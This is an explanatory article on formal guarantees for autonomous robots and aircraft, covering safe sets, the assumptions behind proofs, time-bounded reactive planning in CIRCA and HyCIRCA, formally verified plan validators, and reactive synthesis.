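# Provably safe reactions and provably correct plans in autonomous control: what formal guarantees can and cannot cover

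## What does it mean to prove a plan or a reaction safe?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a computer system should do and proving that it does so. Computer scientists developed them for software, and researchers now apply them to autonomous cars, aircraft and ground robots. Their main attraction is that a proof covers every run of the system, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody carried out. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs".

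A mathematical proof needs an exact subject, and a physical robot is not exact. The proof is therefore about a model, which is a mathematical description of how the robot moves, how its controller chooses commands and what its surroundings can do. "Provably safe" means that this model satisfies a specification, an exact statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do. The value of such a claim depends on which model and which specification were used.

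### Plans and reactions

A plan is a set of actions, in sequence or branching, meant to reach a goal. For example, a robot might drive to the dock, pick up the crate and come back. A reaction is a rule that ties a sensed condition to an action, often with a deadline. For example, the robot might have to brake within a twentieth of a second if an obstacle comes closer than its stopping distance.

How much a machine can rely on a plan alone depends on how predictable the model is. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) explains that a fixed list of commands is enough in a deterministic model, where every command has exactly one result. Engineers call this an open-loop plan because sensor readings don't change it. When a command can have several results (a wheel slips, a pedestrian steps out), the controller must choose each command based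 on what has happened so far. This is a feedback strategy, which is in effect a large set of reactions.

A late reaction can be as bad as a wrong one. By 1995, control researchers could already prove that a given control system would keep pace with its environment. *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) examines how a machine could construct such control plans for itself.

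### Safety and liveness

Specifications come in two basic kinds, which call for different proofs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by treating an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, such as a collision, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour. For example, a robot that must eventually reach the dock could still arrive after a week's delay.

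"The robot reaches the dock" is a liveness property, but "the robot reaches the dock within ten minutes" is a safety property, because once ten minutes have passed without the robot docking, the failure is clear and permanent. Reactions with deadlines are therefore safety properties, even when the required action is something good.

To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a measure of the remaining work that shrinks with every step and cannot shrink forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, the standard robot task, which Yin and colleagues write as **F** Goal ∧ **G** ¬Bad, requires the robot to eventually reach the goal region (liveness) and always stay out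 of the bad region (safety).

Neither half is much use alone. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A robot maker could therefore prove a robot safe by never letting it leave its charger.

### The car and the wall

A system can obey every safety rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, where the only rule is not to hit the wall. The car has not hit it yet, so its state lies in the constraint set, the set of states that break no rule at this moment. But the car will cover the two feet in about 14 milliseconds, and stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of roughly 170 times gravity, so it cannot avoid the crash.

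The safe set is a smaller set inside the constraint set. It contains the states from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule. For example, suppose a car is heading straight at a wall and its brakes can slow it at a rate b. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the car is in the safe set as long as v²/(2b) is no greater than the distance left.

The set is useful because it is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. Checking that the system is inside now is therefore enough to show that it will stay inside. For smooth motion, Nagumo's theorem lets us prove forward invariance by checking only that the motion does not lead outwards at any point on the set's edge.

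Invariance is a property of the closed loop, meaning the controller, the machine and its environment acting on each other continuously. The same car has a smaller safe set if its controller brakes late. As Hobbs and colleagues stress, safety in this sense is undefined until somebody specifies the controller. Engineers can seldom compute the largest possible safe set for a complicated machine, so they use a smaller one that they can prove invariant. This rules out some manoeuvres that would have been safe.

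### From the model to the machine

All of this happens on paper. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers, set out how a result on paper can become a fact about a machine. A model-level guarantee is a property proved of the model m, together with any data x used in building it. A real-world guarantee is the same property claimed of the actual system w in its actual environment e. Assumptions connect the two:

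(m, x satisfy the model-level guarantee) and (w, e, m, x satisfy the assumptions) ⇒ (w, e satisfy the real-world guarantee)

Li and colleagues require each assumption to be a statement that could turn out to be true or false. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, because no observation could show it to be false. The scheme also depends on a complete list of assumptions, and the mathematics cannot show that the list is complete. If an engineer forgets to list the assumption that the floor is dry, the proof can be valid and still not guarantee safety on a wet floor.

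A small robot shows how the pieces fit. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, modelled a wheeled robot that at each cycle may brake, stay put if it has already stopped, or accelerate along a new curve. The model permits acceleration only when the distance to every obstacle is greater than

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

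Here v is the current speed, A the greatest acceleration, b the braking rate the robot can count on and ε the longest time between two decisions. The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the extra distance needed in the worst case, where the robot speeds up for the whole of ε before the controller runs again and then has to shed the added speed. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, Mitsch and colleagues proved that, in their model, a robot that starts at rest and follows this rule never touches a stationary obstacle. Their invariant is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/2b.

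At 1 metre per second, with A at 1 m/s², ε at 0.05 seconds and brakes that deliver 2 m/s², the rule requires 0.33 metres. With brakes half as strong, it requires 0.61. If the designer takes the 2 m/s² figure from a data sheet, but the robot meets a wet floor where it can brake at only 1 m/s², the rule still permits acceleration at 0.40 metres from a crate. The robot speeds up for one cycle, brakes at the next, and hits the crate at about 0.64 metres per second. On a dry floor it would have stopped 7 centimetres short of the crate. The theorem is still true of the model, but its guarantee doesn't cover the robot on the wet floor because the braking assumption is false there.

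Besides its assumption about the brakes, the proof assumes that the obstacles stay still, the controller runs at least once every ε seconds, and the robot measures its position correctly. Mitsch and colleagues relax some of these assumptions in later models. For example, the robot can have a position error of at most Δ if it keeps an extra Δ of distance. Bounded error is a much better assumption to depend on than perfect sensing, but the proof still holds only if the error stays within the bound.

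Computer-checked proof helps expose assumptions that a claim needs but does not state. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a bouncing ball that starts at height H. The formula stating that the ball never rises above H is false, because it doesn't rule out an initial upward throw or a bounce that increases the ball's speed. The version Platzer gives as valid adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and that the bounce exactly reverses the ball's velocity. A theorem prover will not accept the proof without assumptions of this kind, but it cannot check whether a particular robot's brakes deliver the braking value b entered in the model.

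Some recent work also tries to prove part of the connection between the model and the physical system. *D-World* (2026) describes a robot planner that checks a short run of commands in a simulated twin before the robot carries them out. Each condition of the task has a margin, a number that is positive exactly when the condition holds. Suppose that some setting of the twin's parameters, within a known range, reproduces all the physical robot's margins to within an error γ. Suppose also that the settings in that range for which every margin exceeds γ form a convex set, one without dents or holes. Then if every margin exceeds γ at every corner of the range, the conditions also hold on the physical robot. The proof takes a few lines, and the planner can run the corner check as an option. The assumptions are now more precise, but an engineer still has to find evidence about γ.

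### The right specification

A system can meet its specification and still be a bad system, so engineers distinguish verification from validation. Proof is part of verification, which Hobbs and colleagues phrase as "Did we build the system right?" They phrase validation as "Did we build the right system?"

Mitsch and colleagues proved that their robot controller meets a specification called passive safety, which allows a collision only if the robot is standing still when it happens. They also observed that a robot could meet this specification by stopping in the path of a vehicle that has no room left to brake. Verification would not have exposed this problem, because the robot would be doing what the specification required. They therefore wrote a stricter specification, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must also leave others enough room to stop, and proved that as well.

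"Validation" also means checking the model against reality. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines it as comparing the conditions under which a property was proved with those that appear in experiment. In the terms of Li and colleagues, this tests the assumptions, and no proof can do that.

### Three ways to get a proof

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for one that breaks the specification. It either finds one, as a sequence of events that an engineer can study, or establishes that there is none. It is the most popular technique for robots. Azaiez and colleagues found it in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed, against 18 for theorem proving. However, the number of states grows much faster than the model does, so people tend to use coarse models.

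Theorem proving means building a proof and having a computer check every step. It works well for continuous motion and for symbols in place of numbers, so a single proof of the robot theorem above covers every value of A, b and ε. However, it takes more human work. In the robot proofs, 85% of the steps were automatic, but people had to supply the crucial invariants.

Both techniques examine an existing controller. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm constructs the controller from the model and the specification, so that it meets the specification whatever the modelled environment does. This removes a whole class of programming mistakes, but any mistake in the specification is built into the controller, and there is no independent design to compare it against.

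### Always, or with a stated probability

Some guarantees hold in every case the model allows. Others hold with a stated probability, which Yin and colleagues write as at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small chance of failure, not a reaction time. The second kind suits environments in which no plan or reaction can ensure safety in the worst case, but the worst case is rare.

A probabilistic safety guarantee should be stated with its assumptions and time limit. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a guarantee for a controller that learns on a simplified model and then runs on the full system. Under six assumptions, the closed loop stays safe up to a time T with at least a given probability, and the bound weakens as the full system tracks the simplified one less accurately. The limit T matters as much as the probability. If each run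 has a 99.9% chance of being safe, a thousand independent runs have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Where the guarantee also depends on a sample of data, Li and colleagues recommend stating both the chance that a run goes well and the confidence that the sample was good enough to support that claim.

A guarantee that a system is "always" safe is not necessarily stronger than one that it is safe "with probability 99.9%", because the "always" holds only if the proof's assumptions do. For moving obstacles, such a proof assumes a maximum obstacle speed. Mitsch and colleagues note that a designer may take that maximum from a statistical estimate, such as the top of a two-sigma range, and that the guarantee then becomes a probability. If speeds are normally distributed, about one obstacle in forty is faster than the assumed maximum.

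### What the proof is about

It is easy to prove something about one object and claim it for another, which overstates the result. Four objects come up often.

Proving a plan safe means showing that its actions, carried out in the model, reach the goal without breaking a rule. The proof covers only that sequence or set of branches, so it no longer applies if the machine departs from them.

A proof can also concern a single component, for example by showing that a neural network's output stays within certain limits for certain inputs. Of the papers that Azaiez and colleagues surveyed, 31 applied formal methods to at least one learned component. The vehicle can still be unsafe even if such a proof is valid, because a steering command within its limits can be wrong for the road.

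When most people hear that a robot is provably safe, they take the claim to be about the closed loop. A proof of that claim has to cover the controller's decisions, the physics and the surroundings together, as the stopping-distance theorem does.

The last claim is that the code running on the machine does what the design prescribes. Other researchers had used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that a C program correctly implements the dynamic window algorithm, the obstacle-avoidance method behind the robot example, but they had only an informal pen-and-paper argument for the robot's motion. Mitsch and colleagues verified the motion but not the code, and they present the two results as complementary. Combining them needs care, though, because the original algorithm assumes the controller can change the robot's speed instantly, whereas the model of Mitsch and colleagues has the controller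 set the acceleration, as a real robot must.

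## How can a machine build reactions that are guaranteed to arrive in time?

The ground robot in the stopping-distance proof has one safety reaction, which people proved correct before the robot moved. A machine that does several jobs needs many reactions, and the set it needs changes as it works. If the machine writes those reactions itself, the time it spends planning also becomes a problem. Planning means searching through possible futures, and the worst search can take several orders of magnitude longer than the average one. Musliner and colleagues point out that reserving enough computing time for the worst case would leave the computer idle most of the time.

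In their design, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture (CIRCA), an AI subsystem searches for plans with no deadline. A separate real-time subsystem only runs the current plan. A scheduler between the two checks that the reactions in each new plan fit into the available time.

The running plan must be able to keep the machine safe indefinitely, because nobody knows when the next plan will be ready. A mobile robot can do this by stopping in a corridor. The machine changes plans only in a state that both the old and the new plan can handle, and it must be able to stay in such a state, or keep returning to one, until the new plan is ready.

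In the technical sense, a real-time system is one whose designers can show in advance that it will meet its deadlines. In *CIRCA*, the thesis behind the architecture, Musliner (1993) gives the counterexample of a database that answers within a few seconds. People call it real-time because it seems quick to them, but nobody has shown that it would meet any particular deadline.

### Test-action pairs

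A CIRCA plan is a repeating loop of test-action pairs. Each pair has a condition to check, an action to take if the condition holds, and the longest time both can take. The planner also gives each pair a maximum period, which is the longest allowed time between one start of the pair and the next.

The main example is a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. A part that reaches the end of the belt stays there until the next one arrives and pushes it off, so the arm must pick it up before then. The arm must also push a button within 30 seconds of an emergency light coming on. Dropping a part or failing to push the button in time counts as failure.

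One of the arm's reactions places a part in the box if the gripper is holding it and it is rectangular. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5, so the reaction's worst-case execution time is 2.7 seconds. Its maximum period is 11.2 seconds.

The arm can still take longer than 11.2 seconds to respond. If the gripper closes on a rectangular part just after the test reads the sensors, the test misses the change, and the loop may not start the reaction again for 11.2 seconds. The reaction then takes up to 2.7 seconds to finish, so the longest delay is 13.9 seconds.

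There is seldom enough time to guarantee every useful reaction, so CIRCA separates two kinds of goal. The planner tries to guarantee control-level goals, whose failure would be catastrophic. Keeping parts on the belt is one, since they might be fragile or explosive. Task-level goals, such as packing the box, get a best effort. If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part to the box, the arm may put the part on a nearby table and go to the button. Reactions that serve only task-level goals can run in time that the guaranteed reactions turn out not to need.

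### Removing every route to failure

The planner's model consists of states, which describe the world at an instant, and transitions between them. One state represents failure. The proof depends on when each kind of transition can happen.

| Transition | Example | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The emergency light comes on | Immediately | May never happen |
| Temporal | Time runs out and the arm fails | A known minimum above zero | May never happen |
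| Action | The arm pushes the button | Best-case execution time | Period plus worst-case execution time |

An action preempts a failure if it always happens first. With P for the action's period, C for its worst-case execution time and d for the earliest time at which the failure could occur, the condition is

P + C < d

For the rectangular part, suppose the next part arrives at least 14 seconds after the gripper closes. The longest delay is 13.9 seconds, so the action preempts the failure. If the next part could arrive after only 13 seconds, the planner would have to bring the period below 10.3 seconds or choose a different action.

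The planner builds a plan and its proof together:

1. It starts from every state the machine might begin in and follows events and temporal transitions to find the states that could come next.
2. Where a temporal transition leads to failure, it chooses an action that satisfies the condition above.
3. It removes the preempted transition from the model, since that transition can never happen.
4. It removes every state that no remaining transition leads to, apart from the starting states, and all the transitions out of the removed states.
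5. It repeats this until no failure state is reachable. If no available action is quick enough, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

Nothing can preempt an event, because an event can happen the moment its conditions hold. If an event leads directly to failure, the only way to prevent the failure is to keep the machine out of the states where that event is possible.

The states that remain form what Musliner and colleagues call a safely-controlled set. It is a forward invariant set, like the safe set in the car example, but made of discrete states. In one version of the robot-arm problem, the full model has more than 5,100 states. The planner examined only 330 of them, because each action it chose made other states unreachable, and the finished plan kept the arm within 158 states.

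The proof assumes that everything the model allows will happen at the worst moment, so it needs no probabilities. Including a state that could never occur therefore wastes some planning effort, but omitting a possible state is more serious because it can leave the machine without a reaction it needs.

### Three reactions and thirty seconds

A single action is often not enough. If the emergency light comes on while the arm is carrying a part, the arm must halt, put the part on the table and push the button. The first two actions do not remove the danger, and each leaves the arm in a new state with the same deadline and less time left.

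The figures below are illustrative, apart from the 30-second deadline. The three reactions take at most 0.5, 2.5 and 4 seconds, and they run one after another in a loop, so each starts at least once every 7 seconds.

| Reaction | Longest delay | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the arm | 7 + 0.5 = 7.5 s | 22.5 s |
| Put the part on the table | 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 s | 13 s |
| Push the button | 7 + 4 = 11 s | 2 s |

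The longest delays add up to 28 seconds, so the chain preempts the failure. Adding a fourth reaction to the loop, unrelated to the emergency and taking up to 2 seconds, raises every period to 9 seconds and the total to 34. The proof then fails, even though the three emergency reactions are unchanged. The scheduler might still save the plan by running the new reaction less often, if that reaction's deadline permits.

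This way of adding up delays is pessimistic because it doesn't account for the order of the reactions. If the original loop runs the three reactions in the order shown, the arm finishes within 14 seconds, because each reaction runs immediately after the one before it. The sum can therefore rule out a plan that would have worked.

The planner also has to avoid plans that loop. Suppose a plan halts the arm when the light comes on and then starts it moving again. The arm would return to a state that the model labels with a full 30 seconds, even though the real deadline had got closer. CIRCA therefore rejects any cycle made only of the machine's own actions.

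### What the guarantee needs

Musliner and colleagues list the information that a machine must have to make guarantees of this kind, and they argue that the list applies to any such system, not just to theirs:

- the relevant features of the world, including what counts as failure
- every external event that could happen, and its effect
- the minimum time before each change that the passage of time can bring about
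- worst-case execution times for all sensing and all actions
- actions and sensing that always succeed
- sensor readings that remain valid until the action based on them ends
- starting states that are all safe
- an action that can preempt each failure that time would otherwise bring

Every controller needs some time to act, so its reactions can be guaranteed to arrive in time only if no state the machine might occupy can lead instantly to failure.

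A sensor reading must still hold when the system acts on it, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Musliner and colleagues imagine a system that checks sensors on a building's doors and then sets off demolition charges. Somebody could walk in after the check and before the explosion. A ring of sensors several metres out would solve the problem, because a clear reading there means that nobody can reach the building for the next few seconds. This is true only if nobody moves faster than the assumed maximum speed.

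The requirement that actions always succeed is more demanding. A robot arm, for example, sometimes drops things. If the designer can set an upper bound on how many attempts the arm will need, the worst-case time can include them all. Without that bound, the proof shows only that the arm will attempt the action in time.

The original prototype did not meet all the listed requirements either. Its real-time subsystem ran on Unix, which could not strictly enforce the timing, and Musliner and colleagues were moving it to an operating system that could. The robot-arm plans were proved safe in the model, but the simulation tests ran on a computer that did not satisfy the proof's timing assumptions.

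### Is a guarantee worth having if the model may be wrong?

Musliner and colleagues argue that a guarantee is worth attempting even though the world may differ from the designer's model. Every designer has some environment in mind, they say, and proving that the system can handle that environment is a gain. Not attempting a guarantee raises the odds of failure. They compare transmitting vital data over a network once with using a protocol that corrects every known type of error. The protocol might still meet an unknown type of error, but it is clearly the better choice if resources are not a constraint.

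The argument works for the protocol because correcting known errors need not make unknown ones worse. It is weaker for CIRCA, whose plans give up efficiency, among other things, to get their guarantees. Musliner and colleagues acknowledge this inefficiency, which arises because time reserved for the worst case often goes unused.

Another drawback is that the plan can react wrongly when the model is wrong. To save time, the planner shortens each test to the minimum needed to distinguish the states that are reachable in the model. The planner originally chose the button-pushing action for four states, each described by eleven features. The shortened test checks only two of those features, that the light is on and that the gripper is free. The action also requires the arm to be free, but the test omits this check because it makes no difference in the model. If the arm gets into a state that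 the model wrongly rules out, the reaction may fire when it should not.

Other designs give up the guarantee so that they can respond to more situations. The "universal plans" of the AI researcher Marcel Schoppers, for example, specify a reaction for every describable state, even those that should be impossible. Which design is safer depends on how often the model is wrong and what each system does when it is, and a proof within the model cannot settle either question.

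Trying to prove that reactions will arrive in time can show in advance that the machine is too slow for its job. If the planner cannot fit the necessary reactions into the loop, it can slow the conveyor or leave a less important goal unguaranteed. Without attempting the proof, operators might learn of the problem only when parts began to fall.

### When the world leaves the plan

Like the robot that never leaves its charger, the original CIRCA planner once produced a plan that was safe only because it avoided the task. The planner had to control an aircraft whose landing gear might fail beyond repair, and it planned to stay on the runway, according to *HyCIRCA* (Goldman, Bryce and colleagues, 2018), the final report of a US Air Force research project.

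To get the aircraft into the air, a planner has to leave some unlikely failures out of the plan, and it then needs a way to notice when one of them happens. *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1997) extended CIRCA to detect three kinds of state that a plan does not properly handle. In a "deadend" state, the machine is safe but the plan cannot reach the goal. A "removed" state is one the planner dropped as too improbable when it could not schedule all the reactions. An "imminent-failure" state is one the planner did not expect the machine to reach, and from which a single modelled transition leads to failure.

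The machine detects these states only if the plan tests for them, so the planner adds test-action pairs, which take up some of the limited time in the loop. When such a test succeeds, the real-time subsystem sends the current state to the planner. The planner works out every state the machine could reach during planning and writes a new plan that covers all of them.

Atkins and colleagues tried this on a simulated F-16. In each of seven test runs, the landing gear unexpectedly went up during the final approach. The two runs without the detection tests both ended in a crash. In the five runs with detection, the aircraft broke off the landing and flew round again. It landed safely in four of them. In the fifth, the gear never came down, and the aircraft circled until it ran out of fuel.

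In one of the two crashes without detection, the planner had allowed for the gear going up and responded by holding altitude, which avoided failure in the model. The aircraft flew straight ahead until its fuel ran out. Atkins and colleagues list altitude, heading, location, gear, traffic and navigation data among the model's features, but not fuel. Detection cannot fix such an omission, because a test can refer only to features in the model.

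Each of the seven test runs was set up to illustrate a particular case, so they do not show how often the method would work. Atkins and colleagues also did not prove that the new plan would arrive in time. They assumed that the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway for the planner to finish before the aircraft crashed.

A one-page follow-up, *Avoiding Failure via Pre-planned Responses and Time-Bounded Planning* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1997), proposes to relax that assumption. When failure could come quickly, the real-time subsystem switches to a contingency plan stored in its own small memory, much as other designs switch to a backup controller. When there is somewhat more time, it loads a plan from a larger store. The planner writes a new plan only when failure is very far off or impossible, and it must then finish within a time limit, which brings back planning deadlines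 but keeps them generous.

### Writing controllers in flight

CIRCA's developers later applied it to unmanned aircraft, whose missions divide into phases. While the aircraft flies to its target, the planner can write the controller for what happens there. Each controller has to check only for the dangers of its own phase. *Hard Real-time Mode Logic Synthesis for Hybrid Control* (Goldman, Pelican and Musliner, 1999) describes a test in which CIRCA's real-time subsystem flew two simulated aircraft on an attack mission. One reaction checked whether enemy radar had detected the aircraft and, if so, released chaff (material that confuses radar). Another switched to the next waypoint when the aircraft reached the current one.

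These controllers had no memory or clocks of their own. Goldman and colleagues accepted this limit because it made the controllers easier to construct, which matters when the machine must write them while it is operating.

Deadlines that carry over from one state to the next are harder to handle when a plan has many branches. *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers* (Goldman, Musliner and Pelican, 2001) gives the example of a bomb in a room. To know whether you can throw it out of the window in time, you have to know how fast you can throw and how long the timer was running before you reached the bomb. Whether an action preempts a failure therefore depends on the whole controller, and the planner cannot check it one state at a time.

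They solved this by putting a model checker inside the planning loop. The planner picks a reachable state that has no action yet and chooses an action for it. The model checker then looks for any path to failure, treating states that still have no action as safe. If it finds one, the planner changes one of the action choices on that path. Otherwise, the planner recalculates which states are reachable and continues until each of them has an action. The safety of the finished controller doesn't depend on treating undecided states as safe, because every reachable state has an action by the last check.

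A deadline in one state can determine what a machine must do long before it reaches that state. One example is a spacecraft entering orbit around Saturn. If its navigation unit breaks during an engine burn, the spacecraft can drift too far out of control in as little as 5 time units. A spare takes between 45 and 90 time units to warm up. If the controller waits for the breakdown before warming up a spare, the spare can be 40 time units too late even with the fastest warm-up. Unless the controller can stop the engine in time, it must have a spare warm before the burn begins.

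The attack mission was only simulated, but other researchers have since used in-flight synthesis on real aircraft. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) describes a system that lets operators specify a new mission while an aircraft is flying the old one. Software then builds a controller for the changeover and the new mission, and uploads it to the aircraft. In one example, the aircraft changes its altitude and camera setting during the changeover, and loads new image-processing software only when the camera is not in use. The researchers flew several missions with real and simulated aircraft. The synthesis guarantees that the changeover follows the specified rules, and the flights are separate evidence that the system works in practice.

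### HyCIRCA and the cost of a better model

CIRCA represents continuous motion only by how long things take. In the HyCIRCA project, from 2016 to 2018, Smart Information Flow Technologies and Carnegie Mellon University tried to add the physics of that motion by combining CIRCA with dReal, a program that reasons about systems with both continuous motion and sudden switches.

A low-fuel warning shows the difference between the timed model and the more detailed one. In the timed model, the aircraft fails if it does not begin an emergency return within 20 time units of the warning. But the warning actually indicates that a certain amount of fuel is left. How long that fuel lasts depends on the aircraft's speed, and whether the aircraft gets home also depends on the distance. The more detailed model includes fuel consumption and position, so it can reveal cases where the 20-unit deadline is wrong.

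HyCIRCA builds a controller using the timed model, then uses dReal to check it again against the detailed model. dReal calculates with approximate numbers, but numerical error cannot make it report that no failure is reachable when one is. If it reports that failure is reachable, the system may be unsafe, or it may only be so close to unsafe that a tiny change would make it so. The safety result covers only a limited number of switches between modes of operation, with a time limit on each mode, so it does not prove that the system is safe indefinitely.

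The project also let CIRCA prove stronger claims about goals. The original planner counted a plan as achieving a task-level goal if some reachable state satisfied the goal, which means only that success was possible. HyCIRCA can check that the machine will reach a goal and stay there. In one demonstration, the first controller avoided every failure and reached the goal, but it left a trap in place that would later undo the success. The new check rejected this controller, and the planner produced another that disarmed the trap first. This check is useful only on a finished controller, because a partial controller that misses the goal may reach it once completed. Safety can be checked earlier, because completing an unsafe controller will not make it safe.

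Better search rules also cut planning time, from 96 seconds to 30 for a vehicle crossing a nine-by-nine grid in gusts of wind, and from 27 seconds to 3.4 in a simpler version. Goldman and colleagues also report that HyCIRCA's mission planner overtook another planner, SMTPlan, as a generator-refuelling problem grew larger. These comparisons are hard to weigh because the published report has the placeholder "FIXME" where the number of trials should be. The evaluation used planning benchmarks, small test cases and aerial-firefighting scenarios, and the report describes no HyCIRCA flight tests.

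Because of the computation required, constructing controllers directly with the full physical model was practical only for small systems. The researchers had planned a version of dReal that would check each partial controller as the planner built it, as CIRCA's own model checker does, but they dropped the plan because dReal was too slow. They also tried checking more elaborate timing requirements, such as "within five seconds, and then for at least three". This worked but performed poorly, so they switched to a method that handles only certain patterns of requirement.

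The report does not settle how cautious the quick model should be when the planner uses it to screen controllers before a slower check with the accurate model. If the quick model is too optimistic, the planner wastes time on controllers that the slow check will reject, but if it is too cautious, the planner discards safe controllers before they reach that check.

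## How is a plan proved correct, whoever or whatever wrote it?

CIRCA builds a plan and its proof together, so trusting the plan means trusting the planner too. The alternative is to check a finished plan. The check needs only the model, the goal and the list of actions, so it works the same way whether the plan came from a search algorithm, a human dispatcher or a language model.

### Checking a plan by hand

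Suppose a robot and a crate start in a storeroom, with the robot's gripper empty and the door to the loading dock open. The goal is for the crate to be at the dock. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

| Step | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the crate | Robot in storeroom; crate in storeroom; gripper empty | Robot holds crate | Crate in storeroom; gripper empty |
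| 2. Drive to the dock | Robot in storeroom; door open | Robot at dock | Robot in storeroom |
| 3. Put down the crate | Robot at dock; robot holds crate | Crate at dock; gripper empty | Robot holds crate |

The starting facts include all the preconditions of step 1. Step 1 doesn't move the robot or touch the door, so step 2 can follow. After step 2 the robot is at the dock and still holds the crate, so step 3 can follow too. Step 3 achieves the goal, so the plan is valid.

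Now suppose the door starts closed. Step 1 still works, but step 2 fails because nothing has opened the door. The check identifies the failed step and the missing fact, but the repair takes some thought. If the robot needs an empty gripper to open the door, it has to do so before picking up the crate.

Planning researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the available actions and another for the objects, starting facts and goal. Under the usual rules, any fact missing from the starting list counts as false, so the check rejects a good plan if somebody forgets to list the open door. An omission can also make the check accept a dangerous plan, for example if driving requires an empty doorway and nobody lists the person standing there.

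### Why checking is cheaper than planning

A plan checker, or validator, goes through a single plan once, whereas a planner may have to search a huge number of possible plans. With ten actions available at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps.

Proving that no plan exists is much harder. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain that a plan is usually short and is its own evidence, but evidence that a problem has no solution can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless the problem classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few computer scientists expect. Their method translates the planning problem into a form that a fast, unverified model checker can search, and a small verified program then checks the evidence the model checker produces. They also proved the translation correct, since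 an error there could make the evidence irrelevant to the original problem.

A model checker can also write plans. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, built a small model checker into the code of a low-powered robot. When the robot meets an obstacle, the model checker tests the claim that no sequence of manoeuvres will get the robot past it, and any counterexample is a plan. An earlier version used a standard model checker and spent about three seconds compiling the model and passing messages, although the search took only about 20 milliseconds. The plans depend on still surroundings and on limited movement errors and sensor noise. Chandler and colleagues gave informal proofs of two properties of the method, which they tested on a real robot.

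### Who checks the checker?

A validator can have bugs too. VAL, which most planning competitions use, is a C++ program with many optimisations. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could treat two different facts as the same if they differed only in their spacing. For example, if an action required the fact "P OA OB", VAL would accept "P O AOB" instead. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted.

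They also wrote their own validator and proved it correct in Isabelle, the proof assistant other researchers used for the obstacle-avoidance code described earlier. They began with a short mathematical definition of a valid plan, which generalizes the check done by hand in the crate example. A plan is valid if there is a sequence of states in which each action's preconditions hold when it starts, each state results from applying the previous action's effects, and the last state satisfies the goal. This definition took 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. They then proved that the validator, a faster and more complicated program, accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan fits the definition.

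The verified program was still fast enough to be practical. On plans from 27 competition domains, its slowest check took about 5 seconds. VAL's slowest took 0.6 seconds, but VAL crashed on 111 instances. None of the competition problems had exposed the mistaken-identity bug, which is a good reason to prove a validator correct instead of only testing it.

Users must still trust the parser, which reads the PDDL files and which Abdulaziz and Lammich did not verify. A parsing error could make the validator check the plan against the wrong problem. Users must also trust Isabelle's small logical core and agree that the 50-line definition captures what they mean by a valid plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020), in *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, later put the proofs and checkers in a public archive.

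Real actions take time and can overlap, which complicates the definition. A lift's door, for example, must stay closed for the whole journey. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the verified validator to such plans. The extended validator checks the conditions that must hold at the start of each action, throughout it and at its end, and it rejects simultaneous changes that interfere with each other. In the paper's tests, it always agreed with VAL and took at most a second per plan.

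### When the environment moves too

The crate plan is valid only if nothing changes except through the robot's own actions. If other people use the door, the robot needs a controller that responds to what they do. Suppose its mission is now to keep travelling between the storeroom and the dock without ever hitting the door. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over time, the mission is:

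**G F** Storeroom ∧ **G F** Dock ∧ **G** ¬HitDoor

As before, **F** means "eventually" and **G** means "always", so **G F** Dock means that, however long the robot has been running, it will visit the dock again. LTL also has operators for "next" and "until", which can express rules such as "do not start unloading until the truck has stopped".

Reactive synthesis treats the mission as a game between the controller and the environment. In each turn, the environment opens or closes the door, then the controller sees the door and moves the robot. The game never ends, and the controller wins if the infinite sequence of states satisfies the formula. A strategy that wins against everything the environment might do is a correct controller.

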